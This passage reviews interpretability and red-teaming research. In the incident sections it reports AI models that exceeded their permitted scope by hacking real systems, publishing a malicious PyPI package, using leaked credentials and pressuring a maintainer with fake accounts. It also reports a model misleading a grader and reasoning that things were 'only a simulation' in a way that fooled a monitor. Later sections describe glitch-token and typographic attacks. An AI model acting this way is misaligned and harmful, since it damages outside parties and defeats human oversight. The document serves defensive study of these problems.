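Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this by running the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. A smaller model picked out the checkable claims in each description and compared them with the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but falsely stated that the passage named a particular chronicle. Across the descriptions, claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about specific details, and most of the false details were related to the subject.

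The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several tokens. In another test, they deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

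All of this evidence concerns claims about the text, which a person can check by reading it. Investigators are usually more interested in what a model suspected or intended, and there is no text to check that against. The same rules of thumb may well apply to those claims, but nobody has shown this. Repetition across neighbouring activations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they contain much of the same information and the verbaliser could misread several of them in the same way.

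The verbaliser may also add conclusions that are not in the activation. It is a capable language model, so if an activation contains "the stated answer conflicts with the tool", the verbaliser could describe it as "deception". A probe or an SAE is much less able to do this because it performs only simple operations on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods, such as the attribution graph, to confirm them.

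NLAs take a lot of compute, which limits their use even for suggesting explanations. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. For a long agent run, someone has to decide which parts to read, and may pick the wrong ones.

### Replies in the wrong language

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote entirely in English, mentioned vodka, and got a reply in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word probably didn't cause the switch.

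The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker writing in English. To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted mentions of each language in the descriptions. In all five, the language the model switched to came up well before the switch. Other foreign languages hardly came up, so the NLA was not mentioning languages at random.

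The researchers suspected that faulty examples in the supervised fine-tuning data had taught the model to look for a user's "real" language on such slight evidence. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to guess that language from subtle traces in the English. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

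This is a better result than most of the circuit studies achieve because it gives developers something they can correct. The NLA led to a specific and rather unlikely prediction about the data, which proved correct. Retraining without the faulty examples would show whether they caused all or only some of the switching.

The same researchers studied another Opus 4.6 failure, which they call "answer thrashing". On one maths problem, the model repeatedly calculated 24 but wrote 48 as its answer, with growing signs of frustration. The researchers had already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers attached, and used an NLA to investigate.

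NLAs can also pick up reasoning that the model never writes down. During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its script saying it had used none. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs also detected unstated evaluation awareness and helped in an auditing game.

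### Asking questions and reading single words

An investigator with a specific question can ask an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Someone investigating the Russian replies could ask, "What is the user's native language?" Researchers train an oracle on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know, for example because the prompt told the model what to talk about. An NLA can be trained without known answers, because its descriptions are checked by reconstructing the activation from them.

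Asking an oracle a question is convenient, but the oracle can then guess an answer from the question. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings moved their oracles' scores by as much as 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a model's reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers attribute part of this to their simple training recipe. Still, an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's answer to a question about languages. In the language-switching case, probably no one would have thought of the right question beforehand either.

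The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, gives a much shorter reading. It turns an activation from the middle of the network into scores for individual words, which indicate the concepts the model is representing at that point. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one fixed table for each layer. Reading an activation then takes little more than multiplying it by the table, so the lens uses far less compute than an NLA. Its output also leaves less room for fabrication, but it can't show how one concept relates to another.

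A few bad measurements can distort a plain average. If three positions give slopes of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and a noisy one gives 8.5, the average is 2.5, about five times the typical slope. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They describe this result as preliminary.

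### From a direction to the training examples

The researchers found the faulty translations because they knew what a faulty example would look like. Investigators often find a feature that drives a failure without knowing which of many thousands of training examples strengthened it.

The standard tool for this problem is the *influence function*, which estimates how a model's loss on one test answer would have changed if a given training example had counted for slightly more. It is slow on large models. It can also give high scores to training examples unrelated to the property under investigation, because a test answer has many other properties. For example, if a reply recommends robbing a bank in a numbered list about money, training examples that made the model more likely to write such lists may also get high scores.

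*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) replaces the test answer with a direction in activation space, such as a probe or an SAE feature, and estimates which training examples pushed the model along that direction. An investigator could start from the "toxic persona" feature, for example, instead of choosing one villainous answer to represent the rest. On emergent misalignment and on real post-training datasets, the method did about as well as ordinary influence functions and scaled better to large amounts of data.

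They also show that simpler methods based on probes approximate Concept Influence, performing comparably and running more than ten times as fast. The simplest imaginable method of this kind would run the model on each training example and project its activation onto the direction. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, a training example with the activation (2, 4) scores 4.4, and one with the activation (3, −1) scores 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0. The investigator would read the higher-scoring example first.

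A fast score like this is likely to be least reliable when the direction represents a broad topic. Suppose someone used a "Russian" direction to look for the cause of the language switching. Russian conversations with nothing wrong in them would also score highly, and they would far outnumber English prompts with Russian replies. A direction for "this user is secretly a Russian speaker" would do better, but an investigator who had it would already have solved most of the problem. The score is also an approximation based on slopes, so it should get less accurate when a set of examples changes the model a great deal, or when the examples matter only in combination. The safest check is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after removing the same number at random.

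### What a model believed when it attacked real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applies several of these tools to four incidents that affected people outside the laboratory. In these incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during tests. All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice target. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts stated which systems were off limits.

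In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of them probably security companies' scanners. The model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a company's database. Throughout the run, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

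In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that view and wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the model's beliefs from the model's own account. The main question for the new investigation was whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, and whether that belief explained what it did.

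The investigators used four methods. They read the model's written reasoning, and they stopped the transcript at many points to ask the model questions. They also edited the transcript and had the model continue from there, which they call resampling. Finally, they examined the model's activations with NLAs and with a *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

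In the first clear result, fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 percent of the tool outputs to be signs of a real system when they saw each output by itself. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the system as real for about 1 percent of its actions. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but something about the situation made it interpret the same evidence differently.

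Soon after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88 percent of its answers to questions. This fell to about 15 percent later in the run and was near zero by the time it published. Telling the model that its answer would be private raised the rate at which it acknowledged harm from 13 to 27 percent. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

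The investigators used resampling to test whether Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation caused its behaviour. Just before it committed to its plan, they added evidence that the systems were real. The share of continuations in which it acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of cases. Since weakening the belief had little effect on how often it went ahead, the belief was probably not the main reason for its actions.

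Part of the explanation may be that Mythos 5 tends to continue a course of action once it has started. When the investigators reminded it to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90 percent of cases. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent.

The evidence from inside the model was weaker. With the template lens, the investigators looked for words of uncertainty such as "probably" in sentences that called the environment simulated. These words appeared in the lens's output at 11.6 percent of tokens, compared with 8.2 percent in similar sentences. The investigators also ran an NLA on 234 actions for which the written reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 cases, or 19 percent, the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this.

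Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own, which seems right. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the NLA described the page as real. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe were trained mostly on ordinary language-model training text, in which payment pages usually are real, so the word "real" may reflect the NLA's training rather than Mythos 5's internal state. It would help to know how often NLAs describe a page as real when the model is working in a plainly simulated environment.

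The NLA also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 denied doing harm. Some descriptions referred to the model "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these descriptions may only summarise the text.

### Similar attacks with different causes

The other incidents looked similar from outside, but the investigation found different causes. In one, an internal research model lost contact with its practice target when the machine shut down automatically. The model used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet around it was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring system, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

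The model was probably lucky to correct what looked like an honest mistake. When the investigators reran it from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts. It had also read the evidence selectively, though less so than Mythos 5. Its reasoning treated 31 percent of the evidence as pointing to a real system, compared with 66 percent for a fresh copy of the model.

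Unlike Mythos 5, this model reliably changed course once its own reasoning contained the right conclusion. When the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, it backed off every time. When they told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. Both its belief about whether the environment was real and the lack of any way to stop affected its actions.

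The NLA descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. They showed no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The numbers are small, but the comparison makes it less likely that the NLA produces such descriptions regardless of what the model is doing.

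Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Its reasoning described the site and its users as real, but when asked, it said in 75 percent of answers that it had permission. In reruns, it acted against the site about two-thirds of the time, with or without further evidence that the company was real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and most of those cases involved only harmless reading of pages. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

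Better recognition of the real internet might have helped the research model. It would have done nothing for Opus 4.7, which had already identified it, and probably little for Mythos 5, which mostly continued its attack when the signs became clearer. A developer who looked only at the attacks might have tried this fix on all three models.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its practice target. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to abandon the task seven more times before the session ended, and in the meantime it broke into another organisation's machine. Anthropic has examined this incident less thoroughly than the other three. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four independently.

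The NLAs and the lens contributed less than rerunning the model with edited transcripts. Anthropic writes that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is slightly odd here, since the written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July. The firmest conclusions came from comparisons, such as running the same model with and without a notice about permission. Such comparisons do not depend on the model's honesty about its reasons.

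### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also tried to find out where Mythos 5's biased reasoning came from. The investigators built 12 test scenarios and had a model grade the reasoning in each run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6.

Reinforcement learning was one possible cause. If it had rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common during training. A classifier found mild forms of it in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0 percent of its late ones, which is evidence against this explanation. The most common form was arguing that breaking a rule was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it.

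A more specific suspected cause was a group of tasks in which the model used imitation websites. Some of these tasks were impossible to solve because they were badly designed, and models sometimes guessed passwords or made up data, reasoning correctly that the site was only a simulation. Mythos 5 did this more than most other recent models, but it did so less often as its training went on.

The strongest evidence concerns training that Mythos 5 did not receive. Anthropic had early versions of tasks designed to teach models when to stop, for example by rewarding a model for accepting failure on an impossible task. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without because staff found it more usable. Weak evidence also suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

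To test this, the investigators went back to a checkpoint from the middle of training, which averaged 5.2 on the biased-reasoning scale, and trained it with a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Because this experiment changed the training itself, it is more convincing than a correlation in the data. It shows that the extra tasks reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't show where the biased reasoning came from. Anthropic found no single root cause and does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5. In the language-switching case, one defect in the data predicted one peculiar behaviour, whereas "biased reasoning" covers many behaviours that may not share a source.

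### The UK AISI incident

A separate incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

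Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the incident became public in August, AISI's researchers did not know when the model had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately and both published their findings on 23 October.

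In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a 2026 study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation, analysed the model's reasoning and asked it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This agrees well with Anthropic's resampling of the PyPI incident, in which the model's actions did not match its stated belief. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

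XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models do better because of better training or because they are aware of being evaluated. The figures from Anthropic's September assessment are consistent with both explanations. In a simulated capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

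Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing such results on the grounds that the model knew that nothing was at stake. They would treat the harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incidents support them, since Mythos 5 also reasoned that nothing was at stake and was wrong.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less useful

The biased reasoning of Mythos 5 misled an automated monitor as well as the investigators. The monitor reads a model's reasoning and actions after the fact. When Anthropic tested it on the PyPI incident, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. It had accepted the argument that everything was simulated. When the investigators removed the written reasoning and left only the messages and tool use, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

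Lindsey (2026) also warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. For years its main aim was to understand neural networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That includes monitoring activations for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't express, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Investigations such as those into the 2026 incidents have taken much of the team's effort,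 because they often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

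## Searching for weaknesses nobody has reported

The investigations so far all began with a failure someone had already noticed. A red teamer has to find the failure first, and trying random inputs is slow. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion different three-token sequences, and most of them don't cause a failure.

Knowing how a model works internally can narrow the search for weaknesses. If a behaviour depends on a particular component, a red teamer can look for inputs that would disturb it and test those first. Most of the founding studies date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. The weaknesses they found are only of historical interest, but later researchers have built on several of the methods.

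### From a circuit to the inputs that break it

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, completes acronyms. The model received three words and the first two letters of their acronym, such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", and had to supply the "O". The search had four steps:

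1. They scored each answer by the logit difference between the correct letter and the highest-scoring other capital, so a negative score means a mistake.
2. They used activation patching, with prompts that had a different third word. Three of the 144 attention heads mattered most, apparently because they find the third word and copy its first letter.
3. They used gradients to search for third words that would make the model fail, and collected 1,000 failing examples.
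4. They measured how much each head had contributed to the wrong answers.

To see which letters were weak, they compared the failing examples with the original data:

score = (share among failures − share in original data) / share in original data

If a letter began 2 percent of the third words in the original data and 14 percent in the failures, its score would be 12 / 2 = 6. A scored about 6 and S about 3, so they were about seven and four times as common among the failures as in the original data. One of the three heads was mostly responsible. When the third word began with A or S, this head consistently raised the model's score for Q. The study doesn't explain why the head favored Q, and it didn't test a fix.

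The gradient search used the output of the whole model, so it would have found the same failures without the circuit. For a task this simple, a tester could also have run through the list of nouns and counted the errors for each letter. That would have given the model's actual error rate, whereas the scores above only show where the search ended up. The circuit helps a defender by locating the fault. The head that favours Q might also cause errors in other tasks that involve copying letters, so those would be sensible to test next.

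A more general problem with searching inside a known circuit is that researchers usually identify circuits by studying how a model gets things right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. One task uses sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is the other name. They kept each circuit running and set the rest of GPT-2 Small to its average activity. The four circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of the prompts it got wrong.

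Only two answers were possible, so whenever a circuit disagreed with the model's wrong answer, the circuit gave the right one. Most of the errors therefore depended on something outside the circuit, and a red teamer who examined only the circuit would have missed them. Zhang and colleagues then used the errors to search for the missing parts. Restoring some of the omitted heads raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on new prompts, and agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

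The researchers found similar gaps in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but some of these gaps arise because errors tend to be close calls, which almost any change to the network can reverse. On a set of hard science questions, one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0 percent of the model's right answers and 54.9 percent of its wrong ones. When they counted only right answers that were equally close calls, the share reproduced fell to 46.7 percent and the gap disappeared. On the task with two names, the gap remained after the same correction.

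Researchers have since used their understanding of a mechanism in a commercial model to find inputs that disrupt it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break a line in text of fixed width. Haiku processes tokens rather than letters, so it has to add up the number of characters in each token. The researchers found features that track the number of characters in the current line, and attention heads that compare this number with the line width. When they replaced the stored count with a different one, Haiku changed its prediction of whether the next word would fit. They also found character sequences, which they call "visual illusions", that interfere with these heads and disrupt the count. They used these sequences as a further check on their explanation. A misplaced line break does no harm, so this is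 a test of the method rather than a safety finding.

### Finding weak tokens from the weights

A red teamer can sometimes find weak inputs without running the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searches for *glitch tokens*, which are in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training data. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

Glitch tokens exist because developers build the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and often from different text. A string that is common in the tokeniser's text gets its own token, but if that string hardly occurs in the model's training text, the model never learns what to do with the token. It may then produce garbled or invented text when the token appears in a prompt. An attacker might also use such tokens to get around a model's safeguards, because they are unlike anything the model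 was trained on.

These tokens can be found in the weights because of *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. The starting list of numbers for an ordinary token also gets regular updates from the text, which keep the numbers from shrinking away, but the list for a token that never appears only shrinks. If decay removes 0.1 percent at each step, each number in that list falls to less than 1 percent of its original size after 5,000 steps. A list of very small numbers is therefore a warning sign that the token was missing from the training text. For models that use the same lists for input and output, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each token's list points in the same direction as the lists of tokens known to be unused.

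They tested the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary by giving the model repetitive prompts that make almost any normal token easy to predict. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1 percent.

For one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, they also ran this test on the whole vocabulary. Testing all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as problem tokens, and testing only the 993 most suspicious confirmed 175 of those. Reading the weights first thus found 92 percent of the problem tokens with 2 percent of the tests. This is unusually good evidence that knowledge of a model's internals narrows a search, because few studies can compare their shortlist with an exhaustive search.

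Land and Bartolo found glitch tokens in every model they tested, up to one with 104 billion parameters. These tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. Apart from a large vocabulary, the main risk factor was a mismatch between the text used to train the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX, which used the same text for both, had only 10 confirmed glitch tokens. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which extended another company's tokeniser, had 2,047.

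The findings also helped identify glitch tokens in closed models. OpenAI had published its tokenisers, and some open models used the same ones, so Land and Bartolo already had a list of likely glitch tokens. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Land and Bartolo also found tokens that caused problems in Claude 2.1, but these didn't seem to affect the Claude 3 models, which probably had a new tokeniser. All these models are old, so the individual tokens matter little now, but the same approach would work on any new model that shares a tokeniser with an open one.

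This is perhaps the most practical of these searches for developers, because they can often find the cause and remove it. In StarCoder2, a model for programming, several tokens for Swiss German dialect words came from a single file that listed solutions to a Wordle game. Google's Gemma team fixed a fault in its tokeniser after Land and Bartolo reported it. Land and Bartolo recommend looking for such tokens after a small test run, before the expensive training begins.

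### Predicting a failure from what a neuron responds to

Models handle glitch tokens badly because they learned too little about them, but a model can also have a weakness because it learned a concept too broadly. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. One of its neurons responded to pictures of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

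If a neuron responds both to a thing and to its written name, writing that name on a picture of something else should fool the model. OpenAI describes a finance neuron in CLIP that responded to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The Decoder reported that CLIP also mistook an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten label. Researchers call this a *typographic attack*, and it requires only pen and paper.

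According to the paper's credits, a team member proposed such attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. One could perhaps have guessed this weakness from the training data alone, since the writing in a picture often matches its caption. Some of the biases the team found by inspecting neurons would have been harder to guess, such as the association with terrorism in a neuron for the Middle East. OpenAI suggests that developers could use these tools to discover such associations before they cause harm.

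Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used the same insight to build a defence, *Dyslexify*. They looked for the attention heads that carry written text into CLIP's overall summary of an image. To find them, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to that area. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one by one, keeping each change only if it reduced the errors caused by misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than a percentage point. Accuracy on one benchmark with misleading labels rose by up to 22 percent, and they switched off no more than about a tenth of the heads in any model. The method worked on versions of CLIP with over a billion parameters, and it also protected a medical model that classifies skin lesions.

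The drawback is that the model gets worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for uses where being misled by text is a bigger risk than failing to read useful text. Those uses would include classifying skin lesions but not reading road signs.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the heads to suppress without labelled images. The method breaks each head's output into learned features and compares the images that activate each feature. Images that activate an object feature look alike, while images that activate a written-word feature may have nothing in common except the text. The heads to suppress are those dominated by written-word features. Across five versions of CLIP and four benchmarks, suppressing these heads improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9 percent and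 reduced ordinary accuracy by at most about 1 percent.

They also tried suppressing a head only when its output was much stronger than usual. For example, if a head's output averages 10 on images without text, with a standard deviation of 2, an output of 17 is 3.5 standard deviations above average, which suggests the head is responding to text. The head stays on for ordinary images, so the defence barely reduces accuracy on them.

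### Building images that reveal planted flaws

Someone had to notice CLIP's odd neurons before anyone could predict a failure from them. *Feature synthesis* is an attempt to automate that step. A program constructs an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or output, and a person checks the image for anything that shouldn't be there. If images built to make a classifier answer "cicada" keep showing forks, the classifier has probably learned a false association between forks and cicadas.

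*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) tested how well this works by planting 12 flaws in an image classifier. Each flaw linked a trigger to a wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face. Four were visual styles that covered the whole image, such as the texture of jelly beans. The other four were everyday objects. For example, the classifier labeled many pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

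The researchers then produced images with nine synthesis methods, two of them new, and showed them to 1,000 people. Each person saw the images from one method, or from all nine together, and tried to pick the trigger for each flaw from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With images from any single method, people picked the right trigger no more than 50 percent of the time on average, and none of the methods worked for the visual styles. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods, but the margin was not statistically significant.

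Even 50 percent would overstate how many people really recognised a trigger, because some of the others would guess correctly. If a share *k* recognise it and the rest guess, then

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 8 = 0.5

which gives *k* = 3/7, or about 43 percent. A real red teamer wouldn't have a list of eight options either. Casper and colleagues point out another reason why their test may be too easy, which is that planted flaws tend to be unusually strong associations.

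They also found that images built from neurons inside the network were less helpful than images built from its output, probably because the network spreads each trigger over many neurons. The 16 attribution methods they tested mostly did poorly at locating a patch, even when given an image that contained it, and few clearly beat a simple edge detector.

*Adversarial Lens* (Dhole, 2025) later used a language model's own internal predictions to create test inputs for it. Dhole converted activations partway through Llama-3.1-8B into predicted words and substituted some of these into essays arguing for or against a position. The same model then judged which of two arguments was better. Its accuracy fell from 42 to 34 percent, and from 60 to 57 percent when it had been fine-tuned for the task. There were only 75 test examples, so these drops amount to about six and two judgements. Some of the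 substitutions improved accuracy, and others made the text ungrammatical. Dhole didn't compare them with random substitutions, so it isn't clear that the internal predictions helped at all.

### From an odd failure to its relatives

The study that best combines debugging and red teaming began with a known failure. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word many times, could break off and write unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigates why, working mainly with LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

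The first clue was that the repeated words in LLaMA-2 received far too much attention, about as much as the first token of a text normally does. Each attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute over the tokens so far. When a head has nothing useful to look up, it directs most of its attention to the first token, where it does little harm. A first token used this way is called an *attention sink*.

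The researchers then traced how the model creates a sink. Early attention heads mark the first token, and a few neurons respond to the mark by making that token's activation extremely large. The large activation causes later heads to attend to that token. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, the large activations shrank for the first token and for the repeated words, so the same neurons were responsible for both.

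The model treated a repeated word as the first token because its early heads attend more to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, and the model uses this to identify it. A word at the end of a long run of copies is in nearly the same situation, because the copies far outnumber the few different tokens at the start.

A made-up example shows how they get lost. Suppose four other tokens come before the run, and a head gives each of them 20 times as much weight as a copy of the repeated word. After *n* copies, their share of the attention is

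4 × 20 / (4 × 20 + *n*) = 80 / (80 + *n*)

This falls from 80 percent after 20 copies to 10 percent after 720 and 1 percent after 7,920. Yona and colleagues proved that as the word is repeated more times, the model's internal state at the last copy approaches the state it has when given that word alone.

To red-team the model, Yona and colleagues then asked what else would confuse the same heads. Different early heads in LLaMA-2 handle different groups of tokens, so a sequence of different words from one head's group should cause the same mistake. The researchers tried such sequences and found the same abnormally large activations, although no word was repeated. The obvious defense, a filter that blocks prompts with long repetitions, would let these sequences through. It is less clear how dangerous the sequences are, because the researchers did not measure how often they disrupt the model's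 output or make it reveal training data.

The researchers also used the explanation to design a repair, which holds the responsible neuron at its normal level for every token except the first. In the examples they show, the repaired model no longer drifted into unrelated text. On five standard benchmarks, run on three models before and after the repair, scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 points, which they call negligible. That seems fair for the two LLaMA models, whose scores went both up and down. For the third model, Mistral, all five scores fell, by 0.48 to 1.11 points, which hints that the repair slightly worsens its performance.

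Several things remain unexplained. Some words don't trigger the failure in LLaMA-2 no matter how often they are repeated, and other models mark the first token somewhat differently. The study also doesn't show how a misplaced attention sink leads to leaked training data. Its main example of a leak is a passage about 3D printing, generated by Pythia-12b, that resembles a web page in the training data. But the passage is a paraphrase, so the model could have written it from general knowledge of the subject.

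Researchers keep finding odd effects of repetition. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) examines how these effects depend on where the model makes its prediction relative to the repeated block. It notes a resemblance to attention sinks but doesn't claim that the mechanism is the same.

### Small models and planted flaws

A sceptic could object that researchers have mostly demonstrated these searches on small models or on flaws they planted themselves.

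| Study | Largest model examined | Origin of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 117 million parameters | Ordinary training |
| Land and Bartolo | Command R+, 104 billion parameters | Ordinary training |
| Casper and colleagues | VGG-19, an image classifier | Planted |
| Yona and colleagues | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters (12 billion for the leak) | Ordinary training |
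| Hufe and colleagues | CLIP, over a billion parameters | Ordinary training |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public | Ordinary training |

Only one of these studies relied on planted flaws, so that half of the objection is weaker than it sounds. It still affects the measured success rates, because researchers can't calculate what share of the flaws a tool found without knowing how many there were. Land and Bartolo avoided this problem by testing a whole vocabulary, which is possible for single tokens but not for whole prompts.

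The complaint about size is more serious. The searches that worked on larger models looked for something simple, such as a token with unusually small weights, or harmless, such as a miscounted line. Researchers seem to have published very few cases in which they used a circuit to find a dangerous and previously unknown failure in a large language model. This may be partly because outsiders can't inspect the best closed models, and the companies that own them don't have to publish what they find.

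Weaknesses also change from one generation of models to the next. Llama-3 needed about nine times as many repetitions as LLaMA-1 before the false attention sink appeared. The new tokeniser in GPT-4o replaced the old glitch tokens with different ones. A defender therefore can't rely on an old list of weak inputs and has to repeat the search for each new model, so it matters how much work the search takes.

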